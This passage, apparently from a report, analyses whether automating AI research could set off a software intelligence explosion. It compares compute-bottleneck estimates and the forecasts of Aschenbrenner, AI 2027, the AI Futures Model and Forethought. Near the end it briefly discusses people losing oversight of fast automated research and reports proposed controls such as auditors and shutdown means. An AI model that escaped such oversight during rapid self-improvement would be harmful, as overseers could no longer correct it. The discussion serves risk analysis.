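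The biggest gap is the compute used to run AI researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they think the share of spending was small for most of the period. If the share was 10%, and this compute grew 10× a year while other inputs grew 3×, total inputs would grow 3.4× a year and the threshold would hardly change. At a share of 30%, total inputs would grow 4.3× a year, which would raise the threshold to about 20% if software improved 3× a year.

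The METR note describes its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It identifies the most uncertain part as how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. Companies could measure much of this effect directly by randomly giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing how much the teams achieve.

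## Testing whether the feedback would stall

The research equation treats research effort as a single quantity that AI systems can expand as fast as software improves. But researchers also need experiments, good judgment and finished training runs, and a shortage of any one could limit progress even if the others were plentiful.

Aschenbrenner raised most of these objections himself in 2024. He expected hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five OOMs, into one year. He listed these possible bottlenecks:

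| Possible bottleneck | Aschenbrenner's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited compute for experiments | Automated researchers could use the same compute at least ten times as effectively |
| A last share of tasks that resists automation | Probably a delay of only a couple of years |
| Limits to how efficient algorithms can get | The last decade brought five OOMs, so another five are probably possible |
| Ideas get harder to find, so extra researchers only keep progress steady | Research effort would grow a million-fold, far more than steady progress has required |
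| Diminishing returns end the burst early | A one-time increase of that size should last for several OOMs |

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

If AI systems did all the thinking on a fixed stock of chips, ideas would become abundant while experiments stayed scarce. The effect on progress depends on whether ideas and experiments are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example because careful researchers learn as much from ten well-chosen runs as hasty ones do from a hundred. They are complements if each idea still needs its own test, so that extra ideas have to wait until chips are free.

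Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to the other, σ is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix towards the cheaper input. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. A common formula for research effort is:

R = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

X is experiment compute and L is now research labour, human or AI. If both start at 1, X stays fixed and σ is below 1, then R can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers the developer adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the ceilings:

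| σ | Greatest possible speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.71 | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | 100× |
| 0.91 | 1,000× |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ were similar in AI research, progress on fixed hardware could never become more than about six times as fast. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speedup would need a σ of at least 0.77.

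### What the laboratories' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They show that if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires a negative β, meaning that discoveries get easier as software improves. They consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies.

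Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices, then looked at how much more compute per employee each company used as compute became cheaper relative to labour. If companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour, the strength of that response is σ.

Researchers need raw compute in one version of the model and experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs in the other.

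| Estimate of σ | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main results disagree sharply. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

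A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by far more than its relative price fell, so compute looks like a good substitute for labour. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. Each researcher can then run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company paid the higher price instead of switching to labour, so experiments and labour look like complements.

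Neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the near-frontier version, this makes the number of possible experiments constant, which they warn could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

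The raw-compute version has better data, but if researchers really need raw compute, adding the size of the largest runs should not change its result. Whitfill and Wu also say that every check gave the same qualitative result, although the 0.89 estimate is below 1 and so implies complements. That value would still allow research to speed up roughly 300-fold under the formula above.

### Why fixed chips need not mean fixed experiments

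If software efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to r = 1. Forethought considers this a serious problem for the compute objection, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed.

This reply fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest run, since those runs use the efficiency gains too. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments researchers can run has fallen for a decade without slowing software progress. At the growth rates given earlier, compute for the largest runs grows 5× a year and the capacity of the world's chips grows 3.3×, so the number of frontier-sized runs those chips could carry out falls by about a third every year. But part of the measured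 software progress may have come from the growth of the runs, through gains that depend on scale, so the record doesn't prove that smaller experiments are enough.

Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by several OOMs. They also measure the value of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Eight AI researchers in a small survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Forethought puts the chance of gaining five OOMs of effective compute in under a year without new hardware at 10–40%.

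Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the borderline case of σ = 1, in which compute sets no hard ceiling but extra labour alone achieves less. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Using natural-log growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for OpenAI's compute and 0.85 for its staff, they calculate the returns to research as:

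r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

With compute fixed, only a third of this counts, which gives 0.32. Ho's later estimate of 10× software progress a year would raise the result to 0.67, and software would have to improve more than 30× a year to push it above 1. This reduction to a third no longer applies if better software also makes more experiments possible, so the calculation leaves the same question open.

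Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle whether the feedback would stall. Researchers could receive randomly chosen compute budgets, and comparing how much they discover would show the extent to which compute limits them. Other tests would check whether algorithms that work in small runs also work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. But testing an algorithm at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

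### The tasks that AI can't do

Suppose AI speeds up 90% of research work by a factor of 100 and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The work that used to take 100 days now takes 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 days, so the whole gets about nine times faster:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Made 10× faster | Made 100× faster | Made 1,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
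| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× |

When AI does 90% of the research work, making it another ten times faster at those tasks barely speeds up research, whereas extending it to 99% of the work makes research more than five times as fast.

The calculation assumes that research needs a fixed amount of every task. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025), allows for weaker bottlenecks, where doing more of one task partly makes up for doing less of another. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the research equation.) If AI does 90% of tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, his formula gives a 28× speed-up for the same budget. The ninefold figure is therefore the pessimistic end of a range, and nobody has measured the upper end.

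Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. If a laboratory spends 20% of its research budget on machines, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by 0.2%. This effect shrinks as machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, because the laboratory then spends a larger share of its budget on people.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a share of human-only tasks that shrinks as AI improves, rather than staying fixed. In the strictest case, where every task is essential, reducing that share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speed-up from 10× to 20×. In that case, with r = 1, the human share would have to halve every time software efficiency doubled to keep progress from slowing. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute.

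The usual candidate for the last 10% is research judgment, which means choosing which question to work on, noticing that a result looks wrong, and deciding when to abandon an idea. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) treat human judgment as indispensable where data are sparse and researchers have to guess at explanations or weigh trade-offs. That is a starting assumption of their economic model, so it isn't evidence of whether AI will acquire such judgment.

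AI systems already have some research judgment. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of AI agents designed a new kind of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another. The design beat an earlier one at two scales. The results suggest that sustained discovery depends on how the team learns from experiments and decides what to try next. Both take judgment, but the agents worked on one well-defined problem within a framework that people had built.

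The remaining 10% may also include more ordinary work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but seldom solve complex debugging problems. One study they cite found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, and another found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out. None of this evidence can show whether the delay would be a couple of years, as Aschenbrenner suggests, or ten.

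### Waiting for training runs

AI systems doing research may find a better algorithm in an afternoon, but they don't become more capable until someone trains a model with it. A leading model takes about three months to train, so retraining could set a minimum length for each round of improvement.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, finds that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With λ = 1, this corresponds to an r of 1.25.

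To double the overall pace, developers must also halve the training time. They can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and therefore in half the time. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining causes a larger proportional delay in the extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, because two are then needed.

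A toy model in the same note gives much longer delays. It starts with an AGI that took 10²⁹ FLOP to train, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how long capability takes to become infinite in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
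| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the toy model, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. The 20% figure is based on the assumption that developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, whereas the toy model starts with long runs and very fast research. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if automated research arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually.

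The toy model may overstate the delay from waiting because it also moves half the compute from research to training. But it may understate the delay by letting developers keep training the same AI with better algorithms, when each new algorithm might require a fresh start. Both analyses also assume that a run can finish sooner when it needs less compute, which becomes difficult near the limits described earlier for very large runs.

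Developers can make some improvements without waiting for a new training run, by giving an existing model better tools, better instructions or faster inference. Other work takes longer. Ho and Whitfill point out that the research equation puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it implies almost instant progress. In practice, experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Better data could also take time to produce, though Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this will slow the feedback without ending it.

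### Apples out of reach

AI agents already find improvements by themselves, and the gains tend to run out quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by comparing discoveries to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, given enough time. Agents are cheaper and pick faster, but they only reach the lower branches:

apples remaining = h × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) × e^(−px)

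Here h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are how fast each picks apples. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and pick five times as fast as people for the same money (h = 0.4, p = 1, q = 5). The agents start well ahead, but they can never pick more than 40% of the apples, however much the developer spends on them. After each side has spent 0.44 units, both have picked about 36% of the apples, and people lead from then on.

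In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of discoveries, and then progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. Running the same agent twice gives less than twice the benefit, because the first run has already made the easy discoveries. In most other models of automated research, more AI labour makes progress permanently faster.

Karpathy's autoresearch project fits this pattern. In about two days, an agent tried roughly 700 changes to a small language model and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. Most were adjustments to existing settings. In the GPT-2 speed contest mentioned earlier, people introduced a new optimiser that cut training time by 21%, while two AI-assisted entries saved about 1% each. Those entries came late in the contest, after the easier gains were gone, so the comparison somewhat understates what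 agents can do.

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how much human work an agent's discoveries were worth in March 2026, about a week in one passage and about a month in another. They call the longer figure a very loose reading of the evidence. Stronger AI systems have appeared since then, and in the model a stronger agent reaches higher branches.

Agents could still start a self-sustaining acceleration if each doubling of their time horizon let them improve the next generation by more than one further doubling without human help. The bursts would then grow. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple discoveries remain at each level of difficulty. The model also leaves out that human discoveries often create new easy improvements and that AI makes human researchers faster, both of which would help the agents. But it also omits the shortage of experiment compute, which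 would slow them.

### Growth spurts and ceilings

AI may improve some parts of model development much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a growth spurt, an acceleration that looks self-sustaining until the slower-improving parts become the bottleneck. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8×. Making that process 100 times as efficient raises the gain only to 1.98×, and further improvements to that process alone cannot raise it above 2×.

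A single component can also reach its own limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, perfect code can only double its speed. This kind of optimization suits AI agents because they can test each change with little compute. Changes to a model's architecture have more room for improvement but take more compute to check, since a small run may not show whether they work at scale. A burst of easily measured gains is therefore weak evidence about how long progress will last.

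The ceiling for software as a whole is probably much higher. Forethought assumes that 6 to 16 OOMs of efficiency gains would remain once AI has fully automated AI research, so even the low end would leave room for Aschenbrenner's five. But his argument for those five is weaker, because he extrapolates from a decade in which training compute also grew enormously. Forethought's figure for fixed compute, given earlier, comes to only 2.2 OOMs between 2017 and 2025.

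### How far a larger workforce would carry progress

Aschenbrenner's answers about diminishing returns rely on the huge increase in the number of researchers. In the apple-picking model, a million copies of the same agent all reach the same branches, so adding copies helps only if the agents can find everything that people can.

Even with fully capable agents, his conclusion depends on experiments. Suppose λ and r are both 1, software has been improving by his 0.5 OOMs a year, and automation multiplies research effort by ten. If effort then keeps rising in proportion to software efficiency, progress stays ten times as fast and software gains five OOMs in a year, as he predicted.

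If a shortage of experiments instead holds research effort at ten times its old level, software gains its first OOM in about nine months. By then the pace has fallen back to 0.5 OOMs a year, and it keeps falling. Having a million times as many researchers would not change this result, but reducing the compute each experiment needs would.

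## Tracing the path from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters usually divide the path from automated AI research to superintelligence into milestones and estimate how far apart they are. Aschenbrenner measures the distance in orders of magnitude of effective compute. AI 2027 first measured it in years of human research, but later switched to a model that depends on how well AI systems choose experiments. These differences make the forecasts' assumptions harder to compare than their dates.

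### Aschenbrenner's count of automated researchers

Aschenbrenner sets out his version of the path in the second *Situational Awareness* essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). He first estimates how many automated researchers could run on the chips of 2027, then how much faster those researchers would improve software.

The count starts from prices. GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, cost about $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought roughly 33,000 tokens. A dollar also rented an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, for about an hour. Aschenbrenner therefore treats one A100 as a source of 33,000 tokens an hour. He expected companies to have tens of millions of A100 equivalents by 2027, and 30 million gives his total:

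30 million × 33,000 ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour:

1 trillion / 6,000 ≈ 170 million human-equivalents

He rounds this up to 200 million and sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

The hardware assumption looks reasonable so far. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 had about the arithmetic capacity of 5.5 million A100s, enough to run 30 million human-equivalents at his rates. If that capacity grows 4× in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it would be enough for about 120 million, if no chips are used for experiments.

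The conversion from tokens to people is much weaker. Aschenbrenner calls 100 tokens a minute a rough order of magnitude, and reasoning models can use many tokens on a problem that a person would solve immediately. If an AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the estimated number of human-equivalent researchers falls by a factor of ten. He also assumes that the price per token stays roughly constant as models improve.

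A developer could run fewer automated researchers at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ parallel copies. With k = 5, one copy that is 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. Aschenbrenner starts with copies that think at five times human speed and ends up with about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed.

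That number seems too high. If the chips support 100 million human-equivalents, they support only 20 million copies that each think five times as fast as a person. The trade then leaves 160,000 copies, still a very large research staff.

### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner puts the software trend at 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so a decade of progress is five OOMs. Fitting that decade into one year requires research to go ten times as fast, which he considers a modest speedup from a million-fold increase in research effort.

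He also makes a rough estimate of whether the acceleration could sustain itself. At 0.5 OOMs a year, software improves 100-fold in four years, while research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps 10-fold over such a period. Two OOMs of progress for one OOM of effort gives an r of 2, but the same shortcut produced a wrong estimate for computer chess.

His central expectation is a year or less from automated researchers to superintelligence, though he allows for a few years. He also describes a slower start, in which the last parts of the job resist automation for a while:

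| Period | State of automation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | AI does most engineering but has blind spots elsewhere | 1.5–2× |
| 2027/28 | AI does more than 90% of research | 3× or more |
| 2028/29 | AI does all of it | 10× or more, leading to superintelligence |

Capability might rise in a few large jumps during that last period. Large training runs take months, so Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might do only one or two of them, each combining several OOMs of improvements that researchers had found in small experiments. People outside the company, and to some extent inside it, would then have little warning before each jump.

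### The milestones in AI 2027

AI 2027 has the best-known set of milestones. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the AI 2027 scenario, and estimate what would follow if training compute stopped growing. For each milestone, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI help, and how much AI would speed up that work.

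| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job, faster and more cheaply | 5× | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the best AI researcher's whole job | 25× | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250× | 95 | November 2027 |
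| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000× | – | April 2028 |

The human-only gaps add up to 118 years, and the forecast fits them into about 13 months. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the speed-up rises smoothly from m₁ to m₂, by the same percentage for each year's worth of human work, then:

calendar time = human-only years × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

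The step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln(5) = 0.40 years, or about five months. The next step takes about four months. The one after that takes only about two months, even though it is the largest gap in human terms.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5× speed-up takes bottlenecks into account. They define a superhuman coder as a system that would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They suppose that coding would go about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up only 5×, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for the results.

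Their four-year estimate for the first gap combines three possibilities. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already about as good at the rest of research, and a 55% chance that it mainly lacks suitable training environments, which would take people two to five years to build and use. The other 30% covers cases where somebody has to solve a scientific problem first, such as how to learn from much less data, which they estimate would take about five years of human work.

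Uncertainty increases at each step. For the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and general superintelligence, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years, which the formula converts to a day and a half and about 1,700 years. The interval for the date of superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and with inputs this wide, the median of one year mostly reflects their intuitions.

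### The AI Futures Model

In the same month their organisation published a replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, and again proceeds through a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. The largest change is a greater emphasis on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Because compute for experiments is scarce, further improvements in coding help less and less once AI does all the coding, while better taste gets more out of each experiment.

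Whether better taste can sustain an acceleration by itself depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how fast AI systems gain taste as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas get harder to find. The model combines these into one ratio, b, which is the time research speed takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. Progress accelerates if b is below 1.

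In the AI 2027 forecast, b was about 0.7, while the new model's median is 1.2. Suppose research speed has to double six times, a 64-fold increase, and the first doubling takes four months. All six doublings take about a year if b is 0.7 and more than three years if it is 1.2.

This difference comes mostly from new estimates of how fast AI systems gain taste, which the AI Futures Project based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. The results still vary widely. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. In others, the acceleration dies out and superintelligence arrives only after compute has grown further. The model also includes growth in compute, so progress can be faster than b alone would suggest.

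With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three. His own odds are 30% and 60%, which puts his median between one and three years. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo mostly agrees, but he trusts the model less to predict how fast this period goes than when it starts.

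That starting date has since moved closer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount from mid-2032. The project's next update shortened the timelines slightly again. Kokotajlo's median is still more than a year later than the superhuman coder's arrival in AI 2027.

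### How quick and how big

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses no list of milestones. It begins when AI has fully automated AI research and asks how many years of ordinary progress would fit into the following year on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden run the research equation many times with different values for three inputs:

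| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from automation | 2–32× |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4–3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software efficiency | 6–16 OOMs |

They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, those would be gains of more than three and more than ten orders of magnitude.

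The distance to the limits matters most for the larger figure. If only six OOMs remain, ten years of progress can't happen, however long it is given. Aschenbrenner points out that the distance must be less than 25 OOMs, since another 25 would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of FLOP. There is little evidence to narrow the range further. Davidson asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review their guesses. He has since conceded in a discussion of the paper that the uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allows, which would put more probability on very large explosions.

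The forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Starting point | Size of the gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Fully automated AI research | Five or more OOMs | A year or less, possibly a few years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | 118 human-only years | About a year |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland's odds) | Automated coder | Depends on research taste | 30% within one year, 60% within three |
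| Davidson and Houlden | Fully automated AI research | More than three OOMs | 60% within one year |

Several people who take the idea seriously thus give Aschenbrenner's central expectation less than a 50% chance. Forethought separately estimated a 10–40% chance of five OOMs in under a year. The forecasts also share many assumptions and some authors, so the four tables that include "a year" are not independent pieces of evidence.

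### Software, chip design and chip production

A software explosion that stopped short of superintelligence might be only the first stage of an intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips.

Intelligence explosions can be classified by the feedback loops that drive them. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology, and in a full-stack explosion, it also expands chip production. Each added loop works more slowly than the one before.

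Suppose software reaches its limits one OOM of effective compute short of superintelligence. If the stock of chips available for training grew 3.3× a year, as the total stock does today, it would supply the missing OOM in just under two years. If automated design and construction raised that growth to 10× a year, closing the gap would take one year. A plateau in software could therefore delay superintelligence only briefly, unless the remaining gap is many OOMs wide or the money for chips has run out.

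Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 OOMs before all three loops reached physical limits. The highest estimate for software accounts for only 16 of these. The loops also differ in who would benefit, because a software explosion could take place inside one company, whereas a full-stack explosion would need chip makers, power suppliers and builders in many countries.

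### No measured scale above human level

All of these forecasts assume that enough additional effective compute produces superintelligence. Nobody has a way to measure how much is enough.

The usual measures depend on people. Most benchmark questions have answers that people already know, so a perfect score can't distinguish an expert from something far beyond one. METR's time horizon depends on how long people take to do each task. Longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people, and Kokotajlo worried in late 2025 that METR would have practically given up by 2027. The AI Futures Project also expects the horizon to become infinite once AI beats people at tasks of every length, so the scale would end at about the point where superintelligence begins.

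Aschenbrenner's example of superhuman ability is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with a move that no expert had expected. Go has a clear winner, so a program can keep improving by playing against itself, and researchers can still rank programs against each other after they surpass the best human players. Faster code and formal proofs also have clear tests of success. But a superhuman legal strategy or research agenda is much harder to define, and harder still to train for.

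The AI Futures Project deals with this by extending the range of human ability. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as the median, the AI gets 16 times (4 × 4) as much as the best. This definition is precise enough to use in a model, but it doesn't show that the progress that took AI through the human range would take it that much further, or what research with 16 times the value would look like.

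Aschenbrenner expects five more orders of magnitude of effective compute to bring another jump in capability of the same size. His only support for this is his comparison of models with schoolchildren. He might be right, but his argument for reaching AGI already relied heavily on that comparison, and it offers no human equivalent for systems beyond AGI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become vastly better at AI research without becoming vastly better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so software efficiency could accelerate even if broad capabilities do not.

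Whether broad capabilities keep up depends on how much of each software gain reaches them. Suppose feedback raises the growth rate of software efficiency by 15% with every doubling. If each doubling also reduces the benefit to broad capabilities by 19%, the net effect is 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93. Broad capabilities would still improve, but their growth rate would fall by 7% with each doubling, even as software progress inside the laboratory appeared to accelerate rapidly.

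Some of this is plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems and a developer can check an algorithmic improvement by running it, whereas other work may lack data to learn from. However, Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. Fast progress might extend to mathematics and most programming, and could spill over into tasks that are harder to check.

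Aschenbrenner relies on that spillover. He expects automated AI researchers to remove whatever still prevents AI from doing other cognitive work, and then to solve robotics. He treats robotics as mainly an algorithms problem, which might cause a few years' delay. The AI Futures Project has to make a similar assumption, and says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. A system that could redesign its own training but was merely good at medicine or management would not be superintelligent by the usual definition, though it might still be dangerous or extremely valuable.

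### Objections to scaling as a route

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have long doubted that making language models larger will lead even to human-level intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that a system trained to predict text lacks a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that it can use to foresee the results of its actions. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design that would learn such a model and plan with it. On this view, extra effective compute makes a language model better at predicting text but does not give it a world model.

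He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. The arithmetic is right, but errors need not be independent or permanent. A model that tests its code can find and fix mistakes. The tasks that models complete have also been getting longer, doubling in length about every four months according to the more recent METR trend that Kokotajlo cites.

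Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to the extrapolation itself. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he pointed out that scaling laws are observed regularities that may stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts, not how well it understands. He expected that reliable reasoning would require combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Models have improved a great deal since then, but some of the improvement came from letting them run programs and use other tools, which Marcus can reasonably count in favour of that approach.

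Kokotajlo replies that critics have announced one limit after another in the last ten years, and developers have overcome nearly all of them. He takes two remaining weaknesses seriously. Current models don't keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people do. He wouldn't be surprised if models had come only a small part of the way to human level on either. But he doubts that AI has to overcome these weaknesses before it can automate AI research. Developers could regularly retrain the model on the pooled experience of all their deployed agents, and automated researchers might then find the new paradigm.

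This reply narrows the disagreement, because language models don't have to become superintelligent themselves if they can invent what replaces them. But they would have to be good at the kind of research that is hardest to check and has the fewest examples to learn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30% chance that a scientific problem remains unsolved after the superhuman coder reflects much the same worry. And if the replacement is different enough, OOMs of effective compute measured on language models would be a poor guide to how much effective compute it needs.

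### The September 2026 warning

In September 2026, Alan Chan and a large group of coauthors published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

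Chan and colleagues claim that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. That is roughly a thousand-fold increase, far below Aschenbrenner's figure. It would still be more than enough if the extra researchers could work productively, since fitting three years of progress into three months requires only a twelvefold speed-up.

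In their published summary, Chan and colleagues write cautiously that preliminary evidence "suggests" the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. They add that some experts think full automation could come within a few years. The summary gives no probability for an explosion and no date for superintelligence. It also doesn't conflict with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, two weeks earlier, that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, because that finding concerns today's partly automated research, while Chan and colleagues mostly consider what happens after full automation. A few months of very fast progress would also fit Chan and colleagues' description, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

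Much of what they ask for would reduce the uncertainty. They want frontier companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving and how they divide their research spending. These are close to the figures missing from every estimate of r. They also propose embedded auditors, a limit on how fast capabilities grow and the means to shut down high-stakes experiments, because people might have little or no oversight of automated research once it moves quickly.

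The list of names shows that the idea is no longer confined to a few forecasters. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, although their companies have a commercial interest in what people believe about how powerful AI will become. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about timelines and governance.

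## Checking for acceleration in current evidence

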